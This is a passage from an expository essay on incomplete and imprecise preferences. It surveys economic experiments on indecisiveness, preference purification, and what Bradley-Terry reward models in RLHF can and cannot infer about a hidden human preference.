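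The learner also needs a common scale for the utility functions. Suppose that *a* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. At £25, the money is ahead by 0.067 under the first function and the lottery is ahead by 0.077 under the second, so the average favours the lottery. Doubling every utility in the first function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the money is then ahead by 0.133 under that function and the average favours the money. Measuring mistakes in pounds avoids this problem and is reasonable for a £35 lottery, but it is much less clear what the common unit would be for a choice between careers.

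### Weights when no function is the true one

If no utility function in the set is the person's own, a weight of 2/3 cannot be the chance that £25.50 exceeds some hidden value. On the vagueness account, someone might still be two-thirds confident that £25.50 is better, just as they might be fairly confident that a borderline bald man is bald. But even with complete information, no one could tell whether 2/3 was a better figure than 60%.

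A weight could instead describe how strongly the person leans towards an option. In *Preferences With Grades of Indecisiveness*, Minardi and Savochkin let a person answer with a number from 0 to 1 for how confident they are that one option is better. Their model concerns imprecise beliefs, so the set contains probability distributions over events and there is only one utility function. The number measures how much of the set favours that option. In a companion note (2013), they allow measures that do not add up as probabilities do, so a person's confidence in the money and in the lottery need not sum to 1.

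One could put a similar measure on a set of utility functions. Information that the person leaned towards the money would give a learner some reason to recommend it, but the leaning would not mean that the person gains 50p on average.

In Karni and Safra's *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (2015), people's choices depend on randomly selected states of mind. A weight is then the chance that a particular state of mind determines the choice. On this reading, a weight of 2/3 would mean that the person takes £25.50 about two out of every three times they face the choice. Repeated choices could confirm this, so the weight has a definite meaning even if there is no true value. But the weight describes what the person will do, and a learner would need a further argument to infer what is better for that person.

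Weights may also express a compromise. Dubra and colleagues point out that a single decision maker may consist of several agents with different aims. If a couple share the lottery, and it is worth £24 to one and £26 to the other, weighting their utilities equally is a decision to treat them equally. The weights would need an ethical or practical defence, since the couple have no joint value to estimate. Someone with conflicting desires could weigh them in the same way.

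A learner can therefore justify putting weights on the set of utilities even if none of them is true, but it cannot justify treating those weights as its degree of knowledge about a latent preference. The average gain of 50p depends on treating them that way.

### Imprecise tastes and imprecise beliefs

A person can also fail to rank two options because their beliefs are imprecise. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in tastes from indecisiveness in beliefs. It represents the first with one probability distribution over events and many utility functions, and the second with one utility function and many distributions.

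Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose ways to measure incompleteness in tastes and in beliefs. For tastes, they take a lottery with known odds and find the range of sure sums that the person cannot rank against it. The person's £3 imprecision interval is one such measurement. For beliefs, they take a bet on an event and find the range of known-odds lotteries with the same prizes that the person cannot rank against the bet.

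Suppose a bet pays £35 if it rains next Saturday and £17 if it doesn't, and drawing from a bag of 100 balls pays £35 for a winning ball and £17 for any other. Someone might prefer the bet if the bag has fewer than 50 winning balls, prefer the bag if it has more than 70, and be unable to rank them in between. Their beliefs about rain then range from 50% to 70%. Their attitude to risk doesn't affect this range because the prizes are the same for both options.

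Either source can produce a range of unranked sums:

| Chance of winning | Exponent *a* | Sure sums the person cannot rank against the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 to 0.8 | £23.48 to £26.51 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.63 | about £23 to £27.20 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.5 to 0.8 | £21.50 to about £28.50 |

The person in the middle row has a precise attitude to risk and would value a 60% lottery at exactly £25. A good weather forecast might narrow their range considerably. A learner given only the sure sums could easily mistake the person's doubt about the weather for a lack of settled preferences about money.

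The bottom row assumes that any belief in the range can go with any attitude to risk, which need not be true. *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents preferences with *pairs* of probabilities and utilities. If a person's more pessimistic beliefs about rain always went with less caution about risk, the range would be narrower.

Even when the odds are known, a measurement may pick up more than tastes. Bayrak and Hey suggested that some people have only a rough sense of what 60% means. If someone with *a* = 0.63 treats 60% as anything from 55% to 65%, the lottery is worth between £23.97 and £26.08 to them. That range covers about 70% of the imprecision interval, and Karni and Vierø's method would count all of it as imprecise taste.

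Stakes may matter too. Karni and Vierø prove that in the set representation, the measured range of beliefs does not depend on the prizes. But in Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), people have a definite preference only if they are confident enough in the relevant beliefs for the stakes involved. Someone could then have a definite preference about a £35 bet on rain but not about a £35,000 one, with the same evidence about the weather.

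### Telling indecisiveness from indifference by choices

Many economists have assumed that the preferences a person reveals by choosing must be complete, since the person always chooses something. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. Their test generalises the small-improvement argument. If a person is indifferent between two options, they should rank both the same way against every third option.

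Suppose the person with the response table is willing to take either the lottery or £25 when those are the only options. When £25.50 is added to the menu, they are willing to take the lottery or £25.50, but never £25. This breaks a standard rule, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this rule, if they are willing to choose £25 when the lottery is the only alternative, and willing to choose the lottery from the larger menu, they must also be willing to choose £25 from the larger menu.

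Eliaz and Ok replace this with a weaker rule. It requires the person to be willing to choose £25 from the larger menu only if they would be willing to choose it over *every* option they would take from that menu. They would never choose £25 over £25.50, so they satisfy the weaker rule. An observer can therefore treat them as consistent without assuming that their preferences are complete.

But the distinction between indifference and indecisiveness is partly a convention. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that Eliaz and Ok's condition on indifference does not further restrict which choices the theory can explain.

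The test also does not show whether an indecisive person has a hidden value. In the noisy-reading model, suppose the lottery's true value to a person is £24.80, and they take a fresh reading of it for each choice, with a typical error of £1. They will take £25 over the lottery about 58% of the time and £25.50 about 76% of the time, but they will never take £25 over £25.50. An observer who asks only which options they are ever willing to choose will classify them as indecisive between the lottery and each sum. With enough repetitions, the observer would say the same about £27, which this person would turn down for the lottery about once in 70 choices.

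Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, prove a more general result. They consider models in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random error, and show that these models fit the choices of someone who maximises an incomplete preference. They also say that people may find options hard to compare because they lack information about their own tastes. So "indecisiveness" in this literature can include the ignorance that defenders of latent preferences have in mind.

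Methods that do recover a person's preferences from choices have to assume more. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, develops Savage's idea of using small bonuses to detect indifference, and shows when an observer can work out a unique set of preferences from behaviour. One assumption is that people always choose an option they strictly prefer. On the ignorance account, people sometimes violate this assumption inside the imprecision interval, because someone who values the lottery at £24.80 will sometimes choose it over £25.50.

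## What experiments show about the source of imprecision

Someone who takes the lottery over £25.50 may have misjudged what the lottery is worth to them, or they may have no precise value for it and have taken it only because they had to pick something. A few choices are not enough to tell which, so experimenters have also repeated the questions and offered people ways to avoid choosing.

### Filling in the response table twice

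The response table comes from an experiment at the University of Nottingham. The analysis covered 79 people's answers about 33 lotteries, with each person seeing roughly half of them. On average, 87% of the people who saw a lottery reported an imprecision interval for it, ranging from 61% for the lottery that caused the least doubt to 100% for the one that caused the most.

The economists paid people according to their forced choices but had no way to reward honest "not sure" answers. People with precise values might have added a margin of doubt because they thought the economists wanted one, but this is less likely given how closely the widths of the intervals followed the lotteries' prizes and odds. When the gap between a lottery's prizes grew from £4 to £24 and the odds stayed the same, the average interval stayed at 25% to 27% of the gap. Intervals were narrower for lotteries that were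 almost certain to pay one particular prize. Both kinds of account can explain this pattern. A hidden value is harder to judge when the prizes are far apart, and the values given by a set of utility functions also differ by more pounds.

People valued 14 of the lotteries a second time, after other tables and about 15 minutes of unrelated tasks. The average interval widened for seven of these lotteries and narrowed for the other seven, and the average change was about 0.5%. If people had combined their first and second impressions of a lottery, and the errors in the two were independent, their intervals should have narrowed by 29%. However, the economists had deliberately made the first answers hard to remember. Someone who has forgotten their first impression can use only the second, so the noisy-reading model predicts an interval of the same width.

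The result does count against a simpler kind of ignorance, in which people are unsure only because the task is new to them. But each session lasted about 90 minutes, and nobody played a lottery until the end. Other evidence suggests that people sometimes do learn what they want. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues let some participants put off choosing, and separated "hesitant/not-yet-rational" behaviour from simply irrational behaviour. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports that their experiment also produced some evidence that participants learned their preferences by introspection.

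### Why wide intervals go with variable prices

At Nottingham, people's certainty equivalents changed most between the two valuations for the lotteries with the widest intervals. Differences in average interval width accounted for 82% of the differences in variability between the 14 lotteries (R² = 0.82). Individuals with wider intervals also changed their valuations more, even after the economists allowed for the features of each lottery.

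The noisy-reading model predicts that people with wider intervals will also vary more between repeated picks, since larger errors cause both. But the same pattern would appear if people had no precise value and picked a switching point at random each time from a fixed interval. If that interval were £3.29 wide, two picks would differ by about £1.10 on average. The noisy-reading model predicts an average difference of £1.13 for an interval of the same width, and no experiment of this size could detect a gap of 3p.

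The economists suggested two ways to understand the relationship. People may be aware of their own variability and say they are unsure in the rows where they expect to choose differently another time. Or they may be unsure because they lack decisive reasons. The economists illustrated the second idea with someone asked in December 2014 whether François Hollande was president of France. That person might have been unsure because they knew little about French politics, not because they expected to give a different answer the next day.

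Neither reading settles whether there is a hidden value. People could be aware that their impressions of a fixed value vary, or that they have no fixed value. The Hollande example is about a question that has a right answer, so people can also lack decisive reasons because they don't know the answer.

If people chose by taking fresh, unbiased readings of a hidden value, they should on average switch in the middle of their intervals. For 11 of the 33 lotteries, the average switching point differed significantly from the average midpoint, and in 10 of these it was lower, which looks like a preference for certain money when in doubt. However, for a lottery that was almost certain to pay its better prize, people switched nearer the top of the interval. They seem to lean towards whichever outcome is very likely. This could be a bias in reading a hidden value, which would fit the ignorance account,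 or a rule of thumb for choosing when there is no such value.

### Paying people by their estimated preferences

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, gave people a reason to admit that they didn't know what they preferred. More than 1,300 online participants compared gambles, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from their answers, used the estimate to choose for that person in a question they never saw, and paid them according to that choice. Participants could also say that they were indifferent or that they didn't know. "Don't know" answers did not enter the estimate, so anyone who doubted that an answer reflected what they wanted could leave it out.

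In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they did not know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. This is much less doubt than people reported at Nottingham, perhaps because a response table covers every sum near the lottery's value, so even a narrow range of doubt shows up, whereas a pair of gambles may be easy to rank. The payment may also matter. On the ignorance account, someone who thinks they probably prefer one gamble has a reason to answer that someone with no preference lacks, because even a weak clue can improve the estimate.

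Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether people were unsure about the odds. Among the 47% who were uncertain how likely a verb was, 43% said at least once that they did not know which gamble they preferred, compared with 36% of those who were certain of the odds. The share was also the same when they told people the exact probability of winning. So most of the doubt seems to have been about tastes. This doesn't entirely rule out doubt about the options, because someone can still have a hazy sense of what a stated chance of one in three amounts to. It also doesn't show whether people who are unsure of their tastes have precise tastes or none.

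The same people then made the same comparisons without the option to say "don't know" or "indifferent". Their choices violated transitivity far more often, and the answers they could no longer give explain about a third of these violations. 95% of people also reversed at least one preference they had stated when they were free not to answer. These reversals were most common on the questions that other people said they couldn't answer.

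Nielsen and Rigotti interpret the reversals as incomplete preferences that people reveal indirectly, though they accept that errors may explain some of them. The ignorance account also predicts reversals. If two gambles are worth nearly the same to most people, many will say they don't know which they prefer, and many others will state a preference and later contradict it. The experiment is better evidence that forced choices are noisy than that no true value underlies them. Halevy and colleagues add that the payment scheme does not strictly guarantee honest answers, and that participants who preferred to randomise had no way to say so.

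### Letting chance decide

A person might be happy to let a coin toss decide between two options because they cannot rank them, because they are exactly indifferent, or because they want to hedge. Economists describe the taste for hedging as *convex* preferences. If two options are each at least as good as a third, someone with convex preferences finds any mixture of the two at least as good as the third, and may like the mixture better than either option alone. Several experimenters have tried to distinguish hedging from the absence of a preference.

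In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked participants to choose between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour won them €15. They made this choice 21 times, as the first urn's known contents went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. The second urn's contents stayed the same and had been secretly chosen by a colleague with no other role in the experiment. Each time, participants could also let a fair random device decide. Someone who thought the second urn had, say, a 45% chance of winning should have done this at most once, when the first urn had the same chance. About half of the participants did it more than once.

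In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) later looked more closely at people who chose in this way. As Halevy and colleagues describe it, the test was how much people would pay to randomise. Someone with complete preferences who benefits from hedging should pay something, while someone who can't rank the urns may pay nothing. About half of these participants behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third behaved as if they wanted to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Further experiments ruled out mistakes, regret and distorted probabilities as explanations.

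When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the second urn with a safe payment, hardly anyone used the random device more than once. The response table uses nearly the same comparison, yet most people there report a range of doubt. The option's label in the original task, "I am indifferent between the two urns", may have put people off. *Ranges of Randomization* found that the wish to randomise is common and extends beyond close choices. Being unsure evidently differs from wanting a machine to decide, so experiments that treat them as the same may count too many or too few people as unsure.

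### When there is a right answer

Halevy and colleagues ran a stricter test with 218 students, who bet on which of two shapes was larger. In each of 12 rounds, the students chose the left shape, the right shape or any random mixture of the two. For each shape, they also compared the bet with a lottery that had a known chance of winning the same $30 Canadian prize, and gave the chance at which they would switch. They could give a range instead of a single figure. If the lottery's chance fell within that range, they received the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

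Suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. Halevy and colleagues show that complete and convex preferences cannot explain this.

1. At 55%, the student accepts a coin toss between the left bet and the lottery. If their preferences are complete, this toss must be at least as good for them as a 55% chance of winning.
2. The same is true of a coin toss between the right bet and the lottery.
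3. If their preferences are also convex, an equal mixture of the two tosses must be at least as good as a 55% chance.
4. Half the time, this mixture gives the student the 55% lottery. The other half, it gives them a bet on a shape picked at random, which wins 50% of the time.
5. The mixture therefore wins 52.5% of the time, and nobody who wants the prize finds that as good as 55%.

Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and complete, convex preferences could not explain their answers in 43% of those rounds. When students mixed the two bets, their answers were consistent with exact indifference in 32% of cases and with hedging in 38%. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30% to incomplete preferences.

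They also compared two pairs of shapes with almost the same areas. One pair was squares, which a student can compare by side length. The other was rectangles, where both length and width matter.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Students who bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Both shapes given exactly a 50% chance | 50% | 18% |
| A range given for at least one shape | 32% | 54% |
| Answers that complete, convex preferences cannot explain | 19% | 28% |
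| Median time spent answering | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

The students were about equally good at both tasks, but with the squares they tended to treat the bets as equal, and with the rectangles they tended to give ranges. This is similar to the philosophers' claim that options with different strengths are hard to rank in a way that equally good ones are not.

However, one of the shapes was larger. Halevy and colleagues chose this task so that tastes would play no part, since every student wanted the prize and would have bet on the larger shape if they had known which it was. Likewise, counting the balls in the sealed urn would have settled the matter. So people can behave exactly as the theory of incomplete preferences predicts when they are merely ignorant of a fact. If people behaved the same way when choosing between careers, that would not show that there was no fact about which one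 they preferred.

### Randomising over tastes

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, used lotteries with known odds, so that any doubt would be about tastes. He recruited 900 people and kept those who understood the task and answered enough questions. They first used a slider or repeated choices to mix two lotteries in any proportion. Later they chose, in the same way, between one of the original lotteries and their mixture. Someone who made the mixture because they liked it best should now choose it outright, while a strict but noisy preference for that original lottery should lead someone to lean towards it both times. Adeney expected people with no preference to skip both questions and let a computer pick a mixture at random.

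In the main version, about half of the first answers were genuine mixtures. When people gave a mixture first, 76% of their pairs of answers fitted a noisy strict preference and 15% fitted a taste for mixtures. The 76% is only eight percentage points above the 68% expected if people had kept their first answers and chosen their second ones at random. The 15% was below chance, but it rose to 24%, above chance, when Adeney told people that their own mixtures would reappear.

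People skipped only 9% of the first questions. Those who skipped a first question skipped the related second question 24% of the time, compared with 6% otherwise. Adeney concludes that uncertainty about preferences explains little of the mixing. He accepts that skipping gives only a lower bound on that uncertainty, because people like to answer questions and may dislike an undisclosed substitute.

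The experiment is good evidence that hedging is not the main reason people mix, but it doesn't show that they have a hidden preference. Suppose someone has a set of utility functions, none of which is the true one, and 70% of them favour lottery A over lottery B. Every function that ranks A above B also ranks A above a mixture of the two. If the person picks a function at random each time they choose, they will lean towards A in both parts of the experiment, and Adeney would count them as having a noisy strict preference.

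In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked 175 students in China to consider two bets. The safer bet paid ¥24 with 70% probability and the riskier one paid ¥80 with 25% probability. To find what each bet was worth to a student, the researchers offered various sure sums in its place. For each sum, the student could pay ¥0.10 to choose the bet or the money, or let a computer toss a coin for free. The researchers also ran this procedure with lotteries instead of sure sums. In all, 65% of the students chose the coin toss at least twice within a single pricing task, which is more often than exact indifference would explain.

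The fee allows a sharper test of the ignorance account than the one Shi and colleagues make. Suppose a student's best guess is that a bet is worth ¥15 to them, and they are offered a sure ¥17 instead. If they pay the ¥0.10 fee and take the money, they end up with ¥16.90. Letting the computer toss a coin is worth ¥16 on average by their own estimate, so they should pay. They should leave the decision to the computer only when the sure sum is within ¥0.20 of their best guess, a range of ¥0.40. The average range was ¥1.35 for the safer bet and ¥4.74 for the riskier one, even counting students who never randomised.

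Many students therefore declined to act on a guess that, on the ignorance account, was worth more than the fee. They behaved more like the learner with a bare set of utilities than like the one with probabilities. This counts against the view that people treat their doubt as ordinary uncertainty about a hidden value. It doesn't refute the view that such a value exists, because the students may have disliked paying fees, enjoyed the coin toss or not worked out what the guess was worth.

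The simple theory of incompleteness also predicted behavior poorly. If people have definite preferences outside a certain range and none inside it, the price they give for a bet should fall within that range. Of the 84 students who had a range for the riskier bet, 44 gave a price outside it, 36 of them above it. The theory also implies that no one should switch between two bets whose ranges do not overlap. Shi and colleagues asked the students to choose between the bets nine times, and half of those without overlapping ranges switched at least once.

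A noisy reading of a single value can produce some switching and some prices outside the range, but the errors should be less lopsided than those observed. Nearly 43% of the students chose the safer bet in their first direct choice but priced the riskier one at least as high, while fewer than 5% showed the opposite pattern. When Shi and colleagues simulated the experiment with one random process behind both choices and prices, these contradictions appeared in at most 26% of cases, compared with 47.5% in the actual experiment. A defender of the ignorance account can say that pricing introduces a bias that choosing doesn't, but then needs a reason to think choosing is the better guide to what a bet is worth to someone.

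### Small improvements outside the seminar room

The small-improvement argument depends on judgements that philosophers report as obvious. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether other people make the same judgements. They compared hard cases, such as choosing between a career in law and one as an artist, with easy cases, such as choosing between jobs at two equally appealing law firms. Adding two extra holidays to one option should make it better than its rival in an easy case, but in a hard case it should improve the option without making it better than its rival.

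A significant majority judged hard cases in this way. Messerli and Reuter describe this as a failure of transitivity, and take the difference between hard and easy cases as evidence against Donald Regan's view that there is always a ranking. The finding shows that philosophers are not the only people who make these judgements. Regan could accept it, though, because he held that people are not justified in judging all the premises true together, and a survey of people's judgements does not show that those judgements are correct.

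Messerli and Reuter also tried to test incomparability directly. They reasoned that if two careers are incomparable, someone who chooses law once it offers extra holidays must be choosing it for the holidays. People who care more about holidays should then need fewer extra ones to choose law. If the careers are roughly comparable, they argued, the number needed should depend mainly on how rough the comparison is. They report evidence that in some hard cases people do not treat the options as incomparable, and they favour rough equality or parity instead.

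The prediction that people who care more about holidays will need fewer extra days to prefer the legal career does not separate the accounts very well. Suppose that an improvement has to be worth £1,000 before someone prefers that career. If each extra day's holiday is worth £100 to them, they need ten days, and if it is worth £200, they need five. This is true whether the £1,000 reflects rough equality, vagueness or errors in judging a hidden value. All these accounts therefore make the same prediction, unless people who care more about holidays also find the careers harder to compare.

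### What further data could show

Field data can be ambiguous in the same way. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single one, and apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. The total number of people choosing each option is enough to put bounds on the distribution of these utilities. To reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, they also use an instrumental variable, a factor linked to people's circumstances but not to their unobserved tastes. If the data reject completeness, some people's choices do not come from a single utility for each option, but the two utilities could also mark the limits of what a voter knows about how much they favour a candidate.

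Repeating the response table many times with the same people would be more useful. In the noisy-reading model, a new impression of the lottery moves the whole imprecision interval. If a person instead picks arbitrarily from a fixed range, their switching point will move but the interval will not. The Nottingham averages hardly moved, but individual shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Someone without a precise value might also draw the edges of their interval a little differently each week, so only a clear result would help distinguish the two explanations.

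Experimenters could also show people their earlier tables. People with a hidden value should then become surer, but people without one might claim to be surer just to appear consistent. Shi and colleagues found that people's prices and direct choices disagree. If these also came closer together, that would be better evidence of a hidden value.

The most informative experiment would lead two groups to think about the same lottery in different ways. One group would start by imagining how it would feel to draw £17 and the other £35, and both would keep thinking until their answers stopped changing. Suppose the groups' average answers were similar before the experiment. If they then settled on similar sums, it would be reasonable to think that reflection had uncovered a value people already had. If they settled a pound or two apart, reflection would seem to have created at least part of the preference,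 although a defender of the ignorance account could reply that one or both groups had kept a bias that no amount of thought removes.

No experiment can rule out that people have a true value they can never learn. The ignorance account can fit any data if the hidden value never makes anyone's answers converge and each way of asking has its own uncorrectable bias. But then the hidden value explains nothing that the errors don't already explain.

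It would be harder still to separate vagueness, incomparability and parity, because someone who follows any of them may choose either option when neither is clearly better. Experimenters could ask people who kept the lottery when offered £26 and then swapped it for £24.50 whether they had made a mistake. On the vagueness account they must have made one, while on the others each choice may have been permissible. If most people said yes, they would at least be thinking about their choices in line with the vagueness account. But they could also say yes because they regret losing £1.50, without having any view about whether their preferences were indeterminate.

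## When a learner may estimate a hidden preference

Suppose the ignorance account is right, and the lottery is worth exactly £24.80 to the person with the response table. A value learner still has to get from the person's answers to that figure. It can do so only under three conditions:

1. A latent preference exists.
2. The person's answers carry information about it.
3. The learner knows the pattern of the person's errors well enough to subtract them.

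The ignorance account supplies only the first condition. The second can fail if, for example, someone is unsure about every sum from £23.50 to £26.50 and, out of habit, always takes the money when unsure. They make the same choices whether the lottery is worth £24 or £26 to them. The learner can conclude that the value is somewhere in that range, but watching more choices would not narrow it down.

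The third condition is harder to meet. Someone who values the lottery at £24.80 and judges that value without bias will make the same choices as someone who values it at £25.80 but always judges it £1 too low. The learner cannot tell them apart by collecting more answers to the same table. It has to learn about the error in some other way or assume something about it.

### Scores fitted to comparisons

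AI companies train language models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human annotators compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the score as a latent utility that developers infer from the comparisons.

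Developers usually connect scores to choices with the *Bradley-Terry model*. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B has the score *r*(B), the chance that an annotator picks A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen, and that chance rises as A's lead grows. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the formula from a simple model in which an annotator has a utility for each answer, a separate random error distorts each utility, and the annotator picks whichever answer then seems better. The formula is exact if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

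Suppose annotators pick A over B in 20 of 30 comparisons. The formula gives 2/3 when the gap is log 2, or about 0.69, so that gap fits best. If they also pick B over C in 20 of 30 comparisons, B leads C by the same amount. A then leads C by 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A over C 80% of the time.

Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every gap and every error would produce the same choices. A gap of 0.69 therefore measures how far apart two answers are relative to the typical error. An annotator who slightly prefers A and never makes mistakes will produce a larger gap than one who strongly prefers it but is careless.

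The formula assumes all three conditions: every answer has a score, choices depend on the gap between scores, and the errors are independent, equally large for every pair, and favor neither answer. Developers can check some of these assumptions against the data. For example, if annotators picked A over C only half the time, the prediction of 80% would be wrong.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which annotators pick answer A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a frequency of 2/3. The model can't fit these choices with any set of scores, because A would have to score 0.69 higher than B, B 0.69 higher than C, and C 0.69 higher than A. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

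Three people with definite preferences can produce this pattern. Suppose one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no latent preference even though each person has one. Since developers usually pool the choices of many annotators, the first condition can fail for the group even if the ignorance account is true of every member.

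Annotators who have no preference and pick at random are harder to notice. Their choices split evenly, so the model gives the two answers equal scores, just as it would if the annotators found them exactly equally good.

### Correcting inconsistent answers

Economists had a similar problem before anyone trained language models. *Preference purification* means inferring the consistent preferences that supposedly lie beneath an inconsistent chooser's errors. Suppose a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about gambles with their health. Ideally, someone would have asked the patient to reconsider. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a way to correct the answers when this is impossible.

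One method relies on *prospect theory*, which describes how people actually choose under risk. In this theory, people treat some probabilities as higher or lower than they are and give losses more weight than equal gains. The analyst accounts for both biases when inferring a patient's underlying utilities from their answers, then works out what a consistent person with those utilities would choose without the biases.

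We can apply the same method to the lottery. The person switched to the money between £24 and £24.50, so we take £24.25 as their price. If they treat a 60% chance as if it were 47%, that price implies an exponent of about 0.83 in the family of utility functions used earlier, so they are less cautious about risk than they seemed. At the true 60% chance, the lottery is then worth about £26.73 to them, more than any of the sums they were unsure about. If they instead treat 60% as 53%, the corrected value is £25.66, so changing the assumed bias by six percentage points changes the estimate by more than £1.

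Bleichrodt and colleagues based the sizes of the biases in their correction on existing estimates from prospect theory, and described this as speculation. They could test the correction by comparing two ways of measuring utilities. An experimenter can ask which sure sum is as good as a gamble, or which chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a sure sum. Under standard theory, both methods should give the same utilities, but in practice they don't. In an experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy. This is good evidence that the correction was roughly right, because the biases affect the two methods differently. The test would not detect another bias that affected both methods in the same way.

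*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes *revealed* preferences, which fit what people do, from *normative* preferences, which represent their true interests. One of its methods for finding normative preferences is to fit a model of behaviour, including mistakes, and then add assumptions about which parts of the model represent the person's interests.

In one example, an investment costs 4 units of utility and brings 6 units one period later. Suppose a person gives later costs and benefits half the weight of immediate ones. Well in advance, the investment looks worthwhile to them, because −2 + 3 = 1. When the time comes to invest, it doesn't, because −4 + 3 = −1. The person therefore keeps planning to invest and never does. An analyst can estimate this halving from the person's choices. But the choices do not show whether the mistake is the plan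 or the failure to carry it out, so the analyst has to decide that on other grounds.

Sometimes it is easy to decide whether to estimate a hidden preference. Beshears and colleagues report that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Since hardly anyone wants to pay a late fee and people learn to avoid them, an analyst can reasonably conclude that the early fees were mistakes and that later behaviour is closer to what people wanted all along.

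Retirement saving is less clear. At four American companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the savings plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically. At a firm that required employees to choose, enrolment was between these two levels. Requiring a choice removes the effect of the default, but employees may still make other mistakes. Beshears and colleagues also point out that the average of many people's choices shows what they typically want only if their errors roughly cancel out. They doubt that errors cancel out among employees who put their retirement savings into their employer's shares.

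### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the whole approach, arguing that it treats a person as an inner agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts their choices. Economists have studied the shell in detail but take the inner agent's rationality for granted, without explaining what kind of reasoning would give the agent consistent preferences.

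In an experiment discussed by Infante and colleagues, students who already owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. It is hard to see why owning a mug should make it worth more than twice as much, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Infante and colleagues contrast this with customers who pay more than they need to for exactly the same energy supply. The cheaper tariff is clearly better, so an analyst can call the more expensive choice a mistake without looking for an inner agent.

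Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed. They ask whether the display would still affect his choice if he had perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, and knew all published information. It might, because seeing the cake could make him want it without any error of reasoning. In that case, correcting his reasoning would not reveal a single preference that is independent of the display.

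Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that the inner agent is implausible but thinks purification does not need one. On her more plausible reading, purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have, given their desires and commitments, and would have if they were rational. For example, a customer who cares only about price ought to prefer the cheaper of two energy tariffs, even if they have never compared them.

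This is a good reply to the psychological objection, but it changes the first condition. The person's desires now have to support one particular ranking, whether or not the person already has that preference. The energy customer's desires do this, but the mug owner's may not. To be consistent, the owner must value the mug at the same price in both situations, but that price could be $4, $5 or $6. Thoma herself argues that rationality can require a precise preference without determining which one.

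### Two utilities that look like one

A person's choices can look as though the first condition holds even when it fails. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers an AI system that learns what someone wants by observing their choices. The person has two utilities, such as how useful and how enjoyable something is, and no settled way of trading one against the other. When forced to choose, they weight the first utility by *w* and the second by 1 − *w*, but *w* varies from one choice to the next.

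Suppose option *x* leads option *y* by 2 on the first utility and trails it by 1 on the second. The overall gap between them is

2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1

If *w* has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap is positive whenever *w* is above 1/3, which has a probability of Φ(0.5 / 0.3), or about 95%, if *w* is normally distributed. A person with only one utility, on which *x* leads by exactly 0.5, would choose *x* just as often if their errors had a standard deviation of 0.3. A learner who sees *x* chosen 95 times out of 100 cannot tell which kind of person made the choices.

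Comparing several pairs helps a little. In each of these cases, *x* has the same average lead:

| Lead on the first utility | Lead on the second | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap | How often *x* is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | always |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 95% |
| 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |

The choices vary more when the two utilities conflict more strongly. The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for this, because it treats errors as equally large for every pair. Fitted to each pair separately, it would put *x* about 3.0 ahead in the second row and only 0.9 ahead in the third. A learner with other evidence about the two utilities could notice that something was wrong.

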